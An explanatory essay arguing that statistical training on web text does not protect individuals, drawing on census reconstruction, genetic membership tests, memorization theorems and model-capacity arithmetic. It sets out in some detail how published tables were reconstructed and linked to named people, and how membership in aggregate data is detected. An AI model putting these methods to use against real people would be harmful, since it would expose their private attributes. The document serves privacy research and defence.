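# Why aggregate statistical use fails to protect individuals in large language model training

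## The claim that statistical use protects individuals, and how to test it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train such models on enormous collections of writing, much of it from the public web, and some of that writing includes real people's names, contact details, jobs and life stories. When people ask whether this puts them at risk, developers usually answer that training is statistical. They say the model learns patterns that run across many documents, so no individual's information survives in it in a form that could do harm.

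Statistical agencies relied on similar reasoning for decades before language models existed. A census produces microdata, which has one record per person, listing for instance their block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The agency then aggregates the microdata, combining many people's records into tables that give totals such as the number of White men aged 26 living in California. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include current and former Census Bureau staff, describes how agencies protected tables less strictly than microdata for half a century because they assumed that tables reveal less. For 2010, the Bureau released individual records only as a 10 percent sample and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people, but it published tables for single census blocks, some of which had one resident.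 The Bureau's later attack on its own tables showed that the assumption was wrong.

Lawmakers drew on the same idea. In the United States, Title 13 of the U.S. Code requires the Census Bureau to keep answers confidential, and Title 44 supports the promise that agencies will use those answers only for statistical purposes. Recital 162 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, goes further by stating that a statistical purpose implies that the result "is not personal data, but aggregate data", and that nobody uses it to support decisions about a particular person (quoted in the UK Statistics Authority's *UKSA Guidance on the Safeguards of Statistical Processing*, 2018).

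That sentence can be read as a condition, under which processing counts as statistical only if the output no longer concerns identifiable people, or as an assurance that statistical processing is inherently harmless. Only the second reading would help a developer argue that processing is safe because its purpose is statistical, and European regulators do not seem to accept it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, warns in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that aggregate data may relate to an individual whenever a technique could reveal information about that individual from the totals. Such data are personal only if someone could also identify the individual by means reasonably likely to be used.

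### From text to weights

A trained language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that uses them to turn a passage into a prediction. It contains no rows. Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with a sentence that breaks off after "she turned". An untrained model guesses more or less at random, but after training on a great deal of text it gives high probability to "right" and some to "around" or "back".

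Multiplying the next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights and each x for a token. Training changes θ in small steps, each averaged over many passages, to raise the probability of the training text. Developers talk about patterns because no model could make billions of sentences more probable with a limited number of weights unless it relied mostly on what the sentences have in common. Trouble could arise because the objective is only to make the training text probable, and the way to do that for a string that no pattern predicts is to encode the string.

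Suppose a ten-digit phone number is stored as one token per digit. A model that has never seen the number might give each correct digit a probability of about 0.1, or about one in ten billion for the whole number. If training raises the probability of each correct digit to 0.9, the model will produce the full number about 35% of the time when prompted with the text that preceded it.

A model has memorized a training text if it gives that text a much higher probability than it would have without seeing it. Extraction means getting a model to output text that it has memorized. Membership inference means determining whether a given record was in the data behind a statistic or a model, which can be revealing by itself if, for example, all the data came from patients of one clinic. A model may have memorized a passage even if nobody has yet found a prompt that extracts it. It may also complete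 a stock phrase perfectly without having memorized it, because the ending is easy to predict.

### The claim in the developers' words

OpenAI writes that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on", and Anthropic writes that models "do not store text like a database". Meta trains its models partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and its *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024) describes the model as "not a database of each person's information". Google's *Generative AI and Privacy* (2024) comes closest to the wording of the old statistical idea. It says that processing is "agnostic about whether or not the training data is personal data", because developers use the data to find patterns and not to identify anyone.

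These statements mix a claim about purpose with a claim about what the weights hold. The claim about purpose may well be true. Anthropic says that it does not use personal data from training to contact people or build profiles of them, and nothing in the research on memorization contradicts that. But purpose does not determine what the weights hold, just as an agency's good intentions do not determine what a neighbour can work out from its tables. The remark about databases is correct about format, since the weights contain no list of records to look up. Text may still be recoverable from them, as it is from a compressed file, which also contains no readable sentences.

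The developers concede part of this. OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) says that when a model repeats training content, it is a rare "failure of the machine learning process", and that this is more likely for content that appears often in the training data. OpenAI now also says that ChatGPT's answers may include personal information about people who appear many times on the public internet. Anthropic removes repeated passages before training and says this can help reduce the chance of a model reproducing them. Google's *Generative AI and Privacy policy recommendations* makes a similar point about near-copies and personal data.

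The strongest form of the claim is roughly that one person's text is a minute part of the trillions of tokens in a training set, and that training mostly keeps what many texts share. Models do sometimes repeat text they were trained on, but on this view they do so rarely, mainly with text that appears on many websites, and developers can make it rarer still. A private individual whose details appear online once or twice would therefore have little to fear. This position is reasonable, and evidence could show it to be wrong.

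### The case that models are not databases

The most developed defence of this claim comes from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a US research centre. In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, Stout (2026) argues that regulators are wrong to apply rules for stored records to systems that hold "probability distributions over token sequences". Stout counts as memorization only the verbatim or near-verbatim reproduction of training text, usually in response to a targeted prompt, and cites measurements suggesting that this is uncommon. Based on tests of Meta's Llama 3 (2024) and Google's Gemma 3 (2025), Stout estimates that a model continues a snippet of training text word for word in about 1 to 4% of cases. In an earlier study of OpenAI's GPT-2, researchers confirmed 604 verbatim extractions among more than 600,000 generated texts, about 0.1%. A later analysis of several open models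 found recoverable training text in 0.03% to 1.4% of outputs.

Stout adds that repetition in the training data is the best predictor of copying, so people with a large public presence, such as academics, journalists and politicians, are the most exposed. A model is unlikely to reproduce a private person's details unless many pages have repeated them. A statement about a named person also does not prove copying. If a model outputs that John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago, it may have only combined a common name with a common profession and a big city.

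The legal half of the argument is that US privacy law generally imposes liability for disclosing, using or misusing identifiable information, not for statistical relationships inside a model. ICLE finds no major federal privacy statute that treats converting text into parameters as storage. HIPAA, the health privacy law, covers health-care providers, insurers and their business partners, so it normally doesn't apply to an independent developer whose web data happen to include medical details.

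Stout is right that invented statements about people are not evidence of memorization and that repetition matters a great deal. But the inference that individuals are safe because such outputs are rare is weak. Stout's definition excludes text that a model has memorized but nobody has yet extracted, so a model looks safe if no attack on it has succeeded. The 604 extractions are a minimum, because the researchers checked only the outputs that their ranking methods selected. Stout also accepts that tests on ordinary text do not directly show whether someone could induce a model to output sensitive personal information.

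Stout lists addresses and phone numbers among the "low-entropy" material that models reproduce disproportionately, meaning text with few plausible continuations. Many people would want to keep these contact details out of a model's answers. The template around a phone number is predictable but the digits are not, so a correct number is strong evidence that the model has memorized it.

Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* raises the risk of leaks and also objects that people never knew of or agreed to this use of their writing. The second objection would hold even if no model ever leaked any text, so it does not bear on whether statistical use protects people from disclosure.

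### The leave-one-out test

A definition of exposure, whether for a model or a table, should not count every inference an attacker can make about a particular person. Abowd and colleagues call it a common misconception that published figures should allow no such inferences, and give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia. In the 2020 census the county had 20,463 residents, of whom 96.7% identified as White and no other race. Anyone who knows that Jane Doe lives there can infer with 96.7% confidence that she is White. This inference does not expose Jane, because it would work just as well if she had never answered the census. Removing one record would change the county's percentage by less than 0.005 points. The information comes from her neighbours' answers, and a census that prevented such guesses would be useless.

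The leave-one-out test checks whether something could still be learned about a person without using that person's record. If so, it is a statistical inference about the community; otherwise, the publication has disclosed something from the person's own answers. Abowd and colleagues also describe a block of ten people, nine White and one Asian. Without the Asian resident's record, the block's race table shows only nine White people, so it gives no way to infer that the tenth is Asian. If the record is included and a second table shows that the one Asian resident is a woman in her early thirties, anyone who knows that only one woman of that age lives on the block can infer that she is Asian. The same steps would work for things neighbours often do not know, such as whether a child is adopted.

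The EDPB proposes this comparison as one way to decide whether an inference depends on a person's data. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data with everything about one person removed, and A the process that produces the release. If an inference about the person works in the same way from A(D) and from A(D′), it comes from the population at large. Someone might infer from "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but that does not make the statement personal data about Connor. For a language model, A is the training run and A(D) is the finished set of weights. Memorization, as defined above, means that the model fails this leave-one-out test for a particular text. Differential privacy turns the same comparison into a guarantee by setting a mathematical limit on how much one record's presence can change the probability of any output.

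The test is harder to apply to text than to census forms. A census has roughly one record per person, but a person's phone number may appear in an old blog, a court filing and a friend's post, so leaving out one document may not leave out the person. An exact comparison would also require retraining the model for every individual. The Census Bureau found the exact comparison computationally intractable even for its own tables, and instead used simpler baselines, such as guessing that everyone on a block belongs to the block's most common group.

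Some inferences that can hurt people also pass the test. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank finds in its old loan records that people with a certain combination of attributes tend not to repay, so it rates a new applicant with those attributes as high-risk. The applicant was not in the records, so using them disclosed nothing about the applicant, who may still be refused the loan. Language models can support similar guesses about people whose text was not in the training data.

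### Two meanings of "aggregate"

People on both sides of this debate use "aggregate" to mean two different things. It can describe the form of the released data, such as totals instead of rows or model weights instead of documents. It can also describe risk reported as an average over everyone in the data. Data released in aggregate form can still expose individuals, and the average risk can be low even when the risk to particular people is high.

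Meta's training-data disclosure describes aggregated consumer information as information "combined from many people that can't be used to identify them". This definition treats a promise of safety as if it followed from the form of the data. Developers can combine records without making it impossible to separate them again, so the promise has to be tested by trying to undo the combination.

Averages can hide the people at risk. In the ten-person block, someone who guesses "White" for every resident will be right nine times in ten. A method that read the actual records would be right every time, so on average the records seem to add only ten percentage points. But for the Asian resident, they raise accuracy from zero to 100 percent. National averages hid such people in the Bureau's study of its 2010 tables. The same caution applies to the rates that Stout collects. If a model reproduces only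 one passage in a thousand, that low rate doesn't protect the person described in that passage, especially if an attacker can choose which passage to go after.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical proofs can show what must follow from any release that answers enough questions accurately enough, whatever its makers intended. They hold only under their assumptions, and they do not estimate how often a commercial model leaks. When the Census Bureau attacked its own tables, it could check its guesses against the confidential answers, which outside researchers can rarely do. However, the relevance of that attack to language models depends on how closely they resemble tables.

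Controlled training experiments come closest to the leave-one-out test. Researchers plant artificial records, known as canaries, or withhold real ones, so they know which of these records the model was trained on. Because repeated training is expensive, these models tend to be smaller than commercial ones. Text extracted from released models shows that real people's details can come out of systems in actual use. Extraction gives only a minimum estimate of what can be recovered, because a stronger attack might succeed where a weaker one failed. It also requires running the same test on comparable text that the model was not trained on, to identify what the model could have predicted anyway. Rulings by courts and regulators settle what the law treats as personal data or as a copy, but they depend on the evidence presented and are less informative about how models behave.

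Safeguards should be judged by the same evidence. Deduplication, differential privacy and unlearning each protect a person to the extent that they make the model more like one trained without that person's data. A lower average rate of copying does not by itself show that they have done this.

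## What proofs show about published totals and trained models

### Differencing

Suppose a company publishes the total salary of its 40 employees, $2,600,000, and the total for the 39 who are under 60, $2,510,000. Anyone who knows who the 40th employee is can subtract the totals and learn that this person earns $90,000. Statisticians call this differencing. A rule against publishing figures for small groups would not have prevented it, because both totals cover dozens of people. It is also a disclosure by the leave-one-out test, because without that person's salary in the data, the two totals would be equal and subtracting them would reveal nothing.

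The company could protect the employee by making its totals slightly wrong. If each total can be off by up to $50,000 in either direction, the difference between two totals can be off by up to $100,000, so a single subtraction reveals little. But in 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors stop helping once an attacker can combine enough totals.

### Reconstruction from inexact counts

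Dinur and Nissim model a database of n people, each with one secret entry, such as 1 if the person has a certain disease and 0 if not. The attacker knows who the people are and can ask how many in a given subset have a 1. Suppose the agency answers this question for every possible subset, and each answer is off by at most E. The attacker then searches for any list of n ones and zeros whose counts all come within E of the published ones. At least one such list exists, because the true database qualifies. Dinur and Nissim showed that every such list differs from the true database in at most 4E places.

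Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, give a proof that takes only a few lines. Let S be the set of people who have a 1 in the true database but a 0 in the attacker's list. The true count for S is |S|, the number of people in it, and the count from the attacker's list is 0. The agency published some answer a for S, and both counts lie within E of a. They can therefore be at most 2E apart:

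$$|S| = \big|\,|S| - 0\,\big| \le \big|\,|S| - a\,\big| + |a - 0| \le 2E$$

By the same steps, at most 2E people have a 0 in the database and a 1 in the list, so there are at most 4E mistakes in all. The attacker doesn't need to know who is in S, because the agency answered for every subset, including S.

With 1,000 people and answers off by up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 entries right. With answers off by up to 50, which is 5% of the database, the attacker still gets at least 800 right. At an error of 125, the guarantee allows 500 wrong entries, which is no better than tossing a coin for each person.

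No agency publishes a count for every subset of a group of 1,000 people, since the number of subsets has 302 digits. Dinur and Nissim also proved a version that needs far fewer counts, roughly in proportion to n, of randomly chosen subsets. The attacker uses linear programming, a standard method for solving large systems of linear constraints, to assign each person a fraction between 0 and 1 so that all the counts fit. The attacker then rounds each fraction to 0 or 1. With high probability, the number of wrong entries is at most a constant times E².

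For this to beat guessing, E has to be well below the square root of n. If a list is wrong about k people, a random subset contains about half of them, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, so the count from the list typically misses the true count by an amount on the order of √k. When √k is well above E, some of the published answers will rule the list out. The square root of n is about 32 for a database of 1,000 people and 1,000 for a database of a million. An error of 100 people in a million, which most users of a table would consider negligible, therefore offers little protection if the agency answers enough questions.

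The attack's queries treat all users symmetrically and tell them apart only by their data, which Cohen and colleagues call crucial. The slow attack works even if only 51% of the answers are accurate to within a small error, and an efficient one works if 75% are. The kind of question matters more. Counts of people with several attributes at once, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, are enough for reconstruction. Simple histograms and counts of people below a series of cut-offs lack the required mathematical property, or have it only weakly, so an agency can protect them by adding less noise.

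The theorem led to the definition of differential privacy a few years later. It also undermined the older rule that tables need less protection than microdata, an assumption that Abowd and Hawes (2022), in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, call "provably false". But published counts can prevent reconstruction and still expose people. Suppose an agency draws a random half of the records, computes its counts from those and doubles them. Nobody could reconstruct three-quarters of the database, because half of the records were never used, yet the counts might reveal everything about the people in the sampled half.

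### Detecting a person in published averages

An attacker may simply want to know whether someone is in the data. Geneticists look for the causes of a disease by comparing people with and without it at hundreds of thousands of SNPs, positions where human DNA commonly varies by a single letter. Researchers used to publish the average frequency of each variant among the participants. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that someone who already has a person's genetic profile can determine whether that person was in the group from such averages, which many researchers had believed could not identify anyone.

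For each SNP j, their test uses three frequencies of the same variant. Y is its frequency in the person's own DNA, which can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 because people carry two copies. M is its frequency in the group, and Pop is its frequency in a reference population with similar ancestry. The test compares two distances:

$$D_j = |Y_j - \mathrm{Pop}_j| - |Y_j - M_j|$$

D is positive when the person is closer to the group than to the reference population. For someone who was not in the group, neither should be systematically closer, so the values of D should average out to about zero. A participant's own DNA, by contrast, has pulled every M slightly towards Y, so the average should be above zero. Homer and colleagues divide the average by its standard error to see whether it is too large to be chance:

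$$T = \frac{\bar{D}}{\mathrm{sd}(D)/\sqrt{s}}$$

where s is the number of SNPs.

Suppose 30% of the chromosome copies in a population carry a variant at one SNP, and a participant in a study of 100 people has it on both copies. Including that person raises the expected frequency in the study from 30% to 30.7%. Chance alone moves the frequency in a group this size by about three percentage points, so one SNP reveals too little to show whether the person took part. Averaging over 50,000 independent SNPs divides the chance variation by more than 200, which makes a shift of a fraction of a point detectable.

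Homer and colleagues tried this on physical mixtures of DNA from known people. In all the mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified every member they tested for, including some who had contributed only about 0.2% of the DNA, with no false positives. In two-person mixtures, the test also flagged the contributors' parents and children. The US National Institutes of Health reacted within weeks. From then on, according to Abowd and Hawes, a study's averages were restricted data unless participants had given informed consent.

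The test turned out to be less reliable than these experiments suggested. In *Needles in the Haystack*, Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009) applied it to 2,287 women from a breast cancer study, divided into two large groups with 200 women left out of both. At a threshold that should have flagged 5% of outsiders, the test wrongly flagged 138 of the 200, or 69%. Neighbouring SNPs tend to be inherited together, so they provide less independent evidence than the formula assumes, and slight differences in ancestry add up over hundreds of thousands of positions. Still, members and non-members had clearly distinct scores, so the averages did contain information about membership. But an attacker without comparable outsiders would not have known where to set the threshold. Membership tests on language models need matched comparisons for much the same reason.

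Adding people to a group helps protect its members, but publishing more averages about them reduces that protection. Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, showed that the power of a test for whether someone is in the group is roughly proportional to the number of independent SNPs divided by the number of people in the group. With about six independent SNPs per person, an attacker who knows the population frequencies well can detect 80% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of outsiders. With about 50 per person, the attacker can detect 99% of members with a false-positive rate of one in a million. Visscher and Hill estimated that the human genome has around 50,000 independent SNPs, so the stricter test works for groups of up to about 1,000 people and the looser one for up to about 8,000.

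### Why accurate models may have to memorize rare examples

Unlike an agency, which decides which totals to publish, a developer only wants a model that predicts well and has no interest in revealing any particular example. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) nevertheless argues that, for some kinds of data, even a better training method could not avoid memorization without losing accuracy.

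Feldman's setting is classification, in which a model assigns each input x a label y, such as the name of the animal in a photo. The definition of memorization is a leave-one-out test for labels:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Feldman's memorization score for a training example is the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on the full set, minus the probability when the same method is used on the set without that example. If those probabilities are 95% and 20%, the score is 0.75. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when the score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5.

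The argument models data as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photos of birds, for example, include many species, taken from different angles and in different surroundings. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. A training set of n examples will therefore contain many singletons, each the only example of its subpopulation. Some singletons come from subpopulations that make up about 1/n of all data. Another example from one of these is reasonably likely to appear later, so memorizing the singleton's label improves accuracy. Others are outliers that will probably never recur, and memorizing them doesn't help. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds. A training method that skips the outliers will also skip useful rare examples, so the most accurate method memorizes both.

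Feldman turns this into a bound on the error rate:

$$\mathrm{err}(A) \ge \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbf{E}[\text{singletons that the model mislabels}]$$

Here opt is the lowest error rate any method could achieve, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation given that it appeared exactly once in the training data. In one case, 50,000 training examples are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are singletons, and each one that the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its error rate. A method that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above opt, which is about 15%.

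The proof assumes that subpopulation frequencies are long-tailed and that nobody knows in advance which subpopulations are useful. It also assumes that a singleton's label is hard to infer from the rest of the data, since otherwise a model could get it right without memorizing it. The conclusion applies only to models that come close to the best achievable accuracy. Experiments on images support it. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorized examples from standard image datasets significantly lowered accuracy, and that accuracy on some rare test images depended on a single similar training image.

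Language modeling fits parts of this account well. Predicting the next token is a form of classification, with the preceding text as the input and the token as the label, and word and topic frequencies have a long tail. The digits of a phone number cannot be inferred from other text. A private person's number will probably never come up again, so learning it probably won't help prediction, but Feldman's point is that the training data may not distinguish it from an obscure fact that will come up again.

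The assumption of near-optimal accuracy is much more doubtful. Failing to memorize one rare passage among trillions of tokens would barely reduce a language model's accuracy. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the experimental work, reports that models seldom memorize text that appears only a few times in the training data. This does not quite refute the theory, because a text can be repeated many times and still be the only example of its kind. But it means that Feldman's theorem should not be used to predict that a model has memorized everything rare.

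### When a model must keep irrelevant detail

A model that memorized only the label "sparrow" for one photo would hardly expose anyone, but retaining the whole example would be more worrying. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) constructed tasks where every sufficiently accurate model must retain whole examples, whatever the training method.

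One task is a simplified version of next-token prediction. Each subpopulation has its own reference string of d random bits. A training example consists of the subpopulation's number and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point and possibly with some errors, and the label is the next bit. At test time, the model receives another such beginning and must predict the next bit. If the training data contain only one example from a subpopulation, the model may later have to guess any bit of that example it did not keep, because the test can be on any position in the string.

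In the simplest case, with a single subpopulation and no errors in the strings, Brown and colleagues prove that the information I in the model M about its training example X satisfies

$$I(X;M) \ge \frac{d+1}{2}\,\bigl(1 - h(2\epsilon)\bigr)$$

where (d + 1)/2 is the average length of the example, ε is how far the model's error rate is above the best possible one, and h is the binary entropy function, which measures the uncertainty of a yes/no event in bits. If ε is one percentage point, then h(0.02) is about 0.14, so the model must hold about 86% of the example's bits on average.

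Another of their tasks shows why some of the retained detail can be irrelevant. Each example is a string of d bits that belongs to a cluster. The cluster fixes the bits at a few positions, the rest are random, and the model must identify which cluster a new string belongs to. Many examples from a cluster would make it easy to find the positions that always agree and discard the rest, but a single example doesn't show which positions are fixed, so an accurate model has to hold a large amount of information about the random ones too. Brown and colleagues point out that the details an accurate model must keep in these tasks, the peculiarities of unique examples from small groups, are those most likely to be sensitive.

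The general result is that the model must contain on the order of nd bits about its training set, a constant fraction of everything in it. Even someone who already knew the true distribution would learn that much more about the particular examples by inspecting the model. The result does not guarantee that anyone could extract this information efficiently. For the cluster task, however, Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on artificial data and, using only the classifiers' outputs, recovered on average more than 97% of the bits in the singletons.

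The result depends on how much data there is. With N equally common subpopulations and N examples, about 37% of the examples will be singletons. With a sufficiently large multiple of N log N examples, there will probably be no singletons, and a far smaller model would then be accurate in some of the tasks. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion, that memorization is necessary in certain high-dimensional problems when there is just one relevant example.

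The proofs also assume that subpopulations are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this greatly simplifies natural language, where a model can predict most of a rare document from what it learned elsewhere. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold without independence. However, the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* describes it as unclear how far such settings generalize to typical datasets. The independence assumption probably fits phone numbers and account numbers better than ordinary sentences.

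### Counting what the weights can hold

There is a more basic, arithmetical reason why these theorems do not carry over directly to large language models. Reconstruction works when the published figures outnumber the unknowns. Abowd and colleagues used census tables containing about 5.0 billion linearly independent statistics, meaning that none can be calculated from the others by adding and subtracting. The tables covered 308,745,538 people, or about 16 statistics per person. Within a block, a reconstructed record consists of a sex, one of 38 age groups, one of 63 race categories and one of two ethnicity categories. These allow 9,576 combinations, so about 13 bits can specify any record. Many of the statistics are zeros, and the total alone does not prove that a solver could find the records, but the tables clearly contained plenty of information.

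The ratio is reversed for language models. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of increasing size. To measure capacity, they used random bit strings, which a model can predict only by memorizing them because they contain no patterns. The amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

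Meta's Llama 3 is an open model with a published token count. The smaller of the two versions that Meta first released has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. If the estimate holds at this size, the capacity is

$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 3.6 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{10}\ \text{bits}$$

or about 3.6 gigabytes. That is one bit for every 500 or so tokens of training text. Suppose that excellent compression could reduce the text to 3 bits per token. It would still take up 45 trillion bits, more than 1,500 times the capacity of the model. The conclusion does not depend on the exact estimate either. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, and even if every one of those bits held training text, the model would be about 350 times too small.

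| | 2010 census tables | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | 308.7 million people | More than 15 trillion tokens |
| Information available to an attacker | 5.0 billion independent statistics | About 29 billion bits |
| Ratio | About 16 statistics per person | About 0.002 bits per token |

Therefore, no attack can reconstruct the whole training set from the weights. An attacker can ask a model any number of questions, but every answer comes from the same weights and cannot reveal information they do not hold. The attacker also has no labels showing which documents shaped which weights, whereas each total in a census table is labeled with the group of people it covers.

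The same arithmetic limits what Brown and colleagues' theorem can prove about real models. The theorem requires an accurate model to hold a constant fraction of its training data, but Llama 3 cannot hold even a thousandth. Either ordinary text does not meet the theorem's assumptions, presumably because most of it is predictable from other text, or the model is well short of the best possible accuracy on rare material, and probably both are true. A larger model trained on the same text has more capacity, so it might retain more rare details.

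However, capacity limits only how much a model can retain, not which texts it retains. A random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so 29 billion bits could hold roughly 870 million of them. A real model needs most of its capacity for other things, and linking each number to a name would take more space. But 100,000 phone numbers would need only about 3.3 million bits, roughly one part in 9,000 of the total. A model could lose more than 99.9% of the information in its training text and still hold all 100,000 numbers.

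## The Census Bureau's attack on its own 2010 tables

The US Census Bureau protected its 2010 tables in two ways. It first swapped the locations of some households with those of similar households elsewhere, targeting households that would otherwise have stood out. It then aggregated people's answers into counts. Every published table came from the swapped file, which has one record for each person in the census.

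After swapping, 96.4% of records still matched the original census responses on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity, although the figure was 74% in blocks with fewer than ten people. The Bureau considered the swapped file too revealing to publish, yet it released block tables computed from that file without further protection. Abowd and colleagues wanted to know whether someone with only the tables could recover the swapped file, and whether the recovered records would reveal named people's answers.

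### Turning tables into equations

One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had only one resident. The race table for the block shows one White person, the table of White residents by sex and age shows a man aged 25 to 29, and the ethnicity table shows no Hispanic residents. Anyone could combine the three tables by hand to get a complete record of that resident, which no single table contains.

Larger blocks need software. The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables. Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the sets, 18 for blocks and 16 for census tracts, which are larger areas made up of blocks. Each count in these tables is a linear equation about the residents:

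$$\sum_{k \in C_j} x_k = t_j, \qquad x_k \in \{0,1,2,\dots\}$$

Here x_k is the unknown number of residents with combination k of sex, age group, race and ethnicity, t_j is a published count, and C_j is the set of combinations that the count covers. For example, the number of White women aged 55 to 59 is the number who are Hispanic plus the number who are not. Because the unknowns count people, they must be whole numbers, which makes this an integer program. For each block and tract, commercial software for such problems searched for a set of records that reproduced all the published counts, and stopped at the first one it found.

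Most block tables group ages into ranges such as 25 to 29, but one table lists single years of age for people under 20. Combining the tables gives the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age groups on every block. An attacker can therefore correctly list residents by sex and age group directly from these counts, and only has to work out each resident's race and ethnicity.

Abowd and colleagues work through a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, with 16 residents. The tables show that four were White, 12 were Black, and none were Hispanic. They also give the sex and age group of all the residents and, separately, of the White residents. Subtracting the White residents from the total gives the last column below.

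| Sex and age | Residents | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Male, 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Male, 30–34 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Male, 45–49 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Male, 55–59 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Male, 67–69 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Female, 18 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Female, 30–34 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Female, 35–39 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Female, 45–49 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Female, 55–59 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Female, 70–74 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
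| Female, 75–79 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **4** | **12** |

No other set of 16 records fits these counts. Someone who knows that a particular man in his late sixties lived on the block can find his record, because only one man there was aged 67 to 69, and see that it lists him as White and not Hispanic. The tables fail the leave-one-out test, because without his record they would have included no man of that age.

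The certainty is only about the swapped file, though. The Bureau might have exchanged the man's household with another, in which case the row describes somebody else. In the second half of their study, Abowd and colleagues measured how often that happens.

### Proving that only one answer fits

In larger blocks, the software's first solution might be one of many. Suppose a block has four women, one White and one Black in each of the age groups 30 to 34 and 35 to 39. If a third attribute is known only for the whole block, there may be several ways to distribute it among the women, and no way to tell from the tables which is right.

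Abowd and colleagues therefore wrote another integer program to find two sets of records that both reproduce the published counts but differ as much as possible. They call this maximum difference solution variability. If it is zero, only one set of records fits the counts, so the reconstruction must match the swapped file exactly. The calculation uses only published tables, so an outside attacker can run it and learn for certain which blocks it has reconstructed exactly.

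Solution variability was zero in 70% of populated blocks, home to 97 million people. These tend to be small blocks, with about 22 residents on average, while the rest average about 114, which is why 70% of the blocks hold only 31% of the population. Elsewhere the uncertainty was limited. Across the whole country, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ from the swapped file in any respect, and the differences could only be in race or ethnicity, because sex and age group are always exact. (Single years of age above 21 are less certain. The software filled them in from the tract tables.)

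Adding tables reduces the variability among possible solutions. In an earlier run that left out two of the race tables, variability was zero for 82.9 million people. Adding those two tables made the reconstruction certain for another 14.3 million. The study used only about 3% of the published statistics and none of the tables about households. The Bureau has since approved releasing the complete reconstruction, and the study's public archive contains the programs and inputs needed to repeat it.

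### Attaching names

A reconstructed record has no name. To add one, an attacker needs an outside list with names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. Abowd and colleagues tried two such lists. The first combined consumer data that the Bureau had bought from four companies between 2009 and 2011, but only 106 million of its 287 million usable entries placed a person in the right block with the right sex and age group. For the second, they used the census responses, with race and ethnicity removed, to simulate an attacker with excellent information.

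The software matched each list to the reconstruction by block, sex and age, using every record at most once. For each match, it copied the race and ethnicity from the reconstructed record to the named person. Abowd and colleagues then looked up that person's actual response. They defined precision as the share of matches in which the copied race and ethnicity were both correct.

To separate disclosure from statistical inference, the study compared the attack with two ways of guessing. One assigns everyone on the block its most common combination of race and ethnicity. The other picks at random in proportion to how common each combination is. On the ten-person block with one Asian resident, guessing in proportion is right about 82% of the time, slightly less often than guessing White for everyone:

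$$\sum_i p_i^2 = 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

where p_i is the share of residents in group i. Both methods start with the true make-up of the block, including the target, which gives them an advantage that a strict leave-one-out comparison would not.

### The people a national average leaves out

Nationally, the attack appeared about as accurate as guessing. With the commercial list, it matched 166 million people, and 68 million of those matches were correct, a precision of 41.2%. Guessing the most common group was correct 45.9% of the time. With the accurate list, the attack's precision was 77.9%, compared with 76.6% for guessing the most common group.

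The first figure is low in large part because the lists were poor. Even if the Bureau had published every original response, using the commercial list would have given a precision of only 49.4%, because so many of its entries had people in the wrong place. The attack also did not try to choose the most likely answer in blocks where several fitted the tables, whereas a real attacker could guess.

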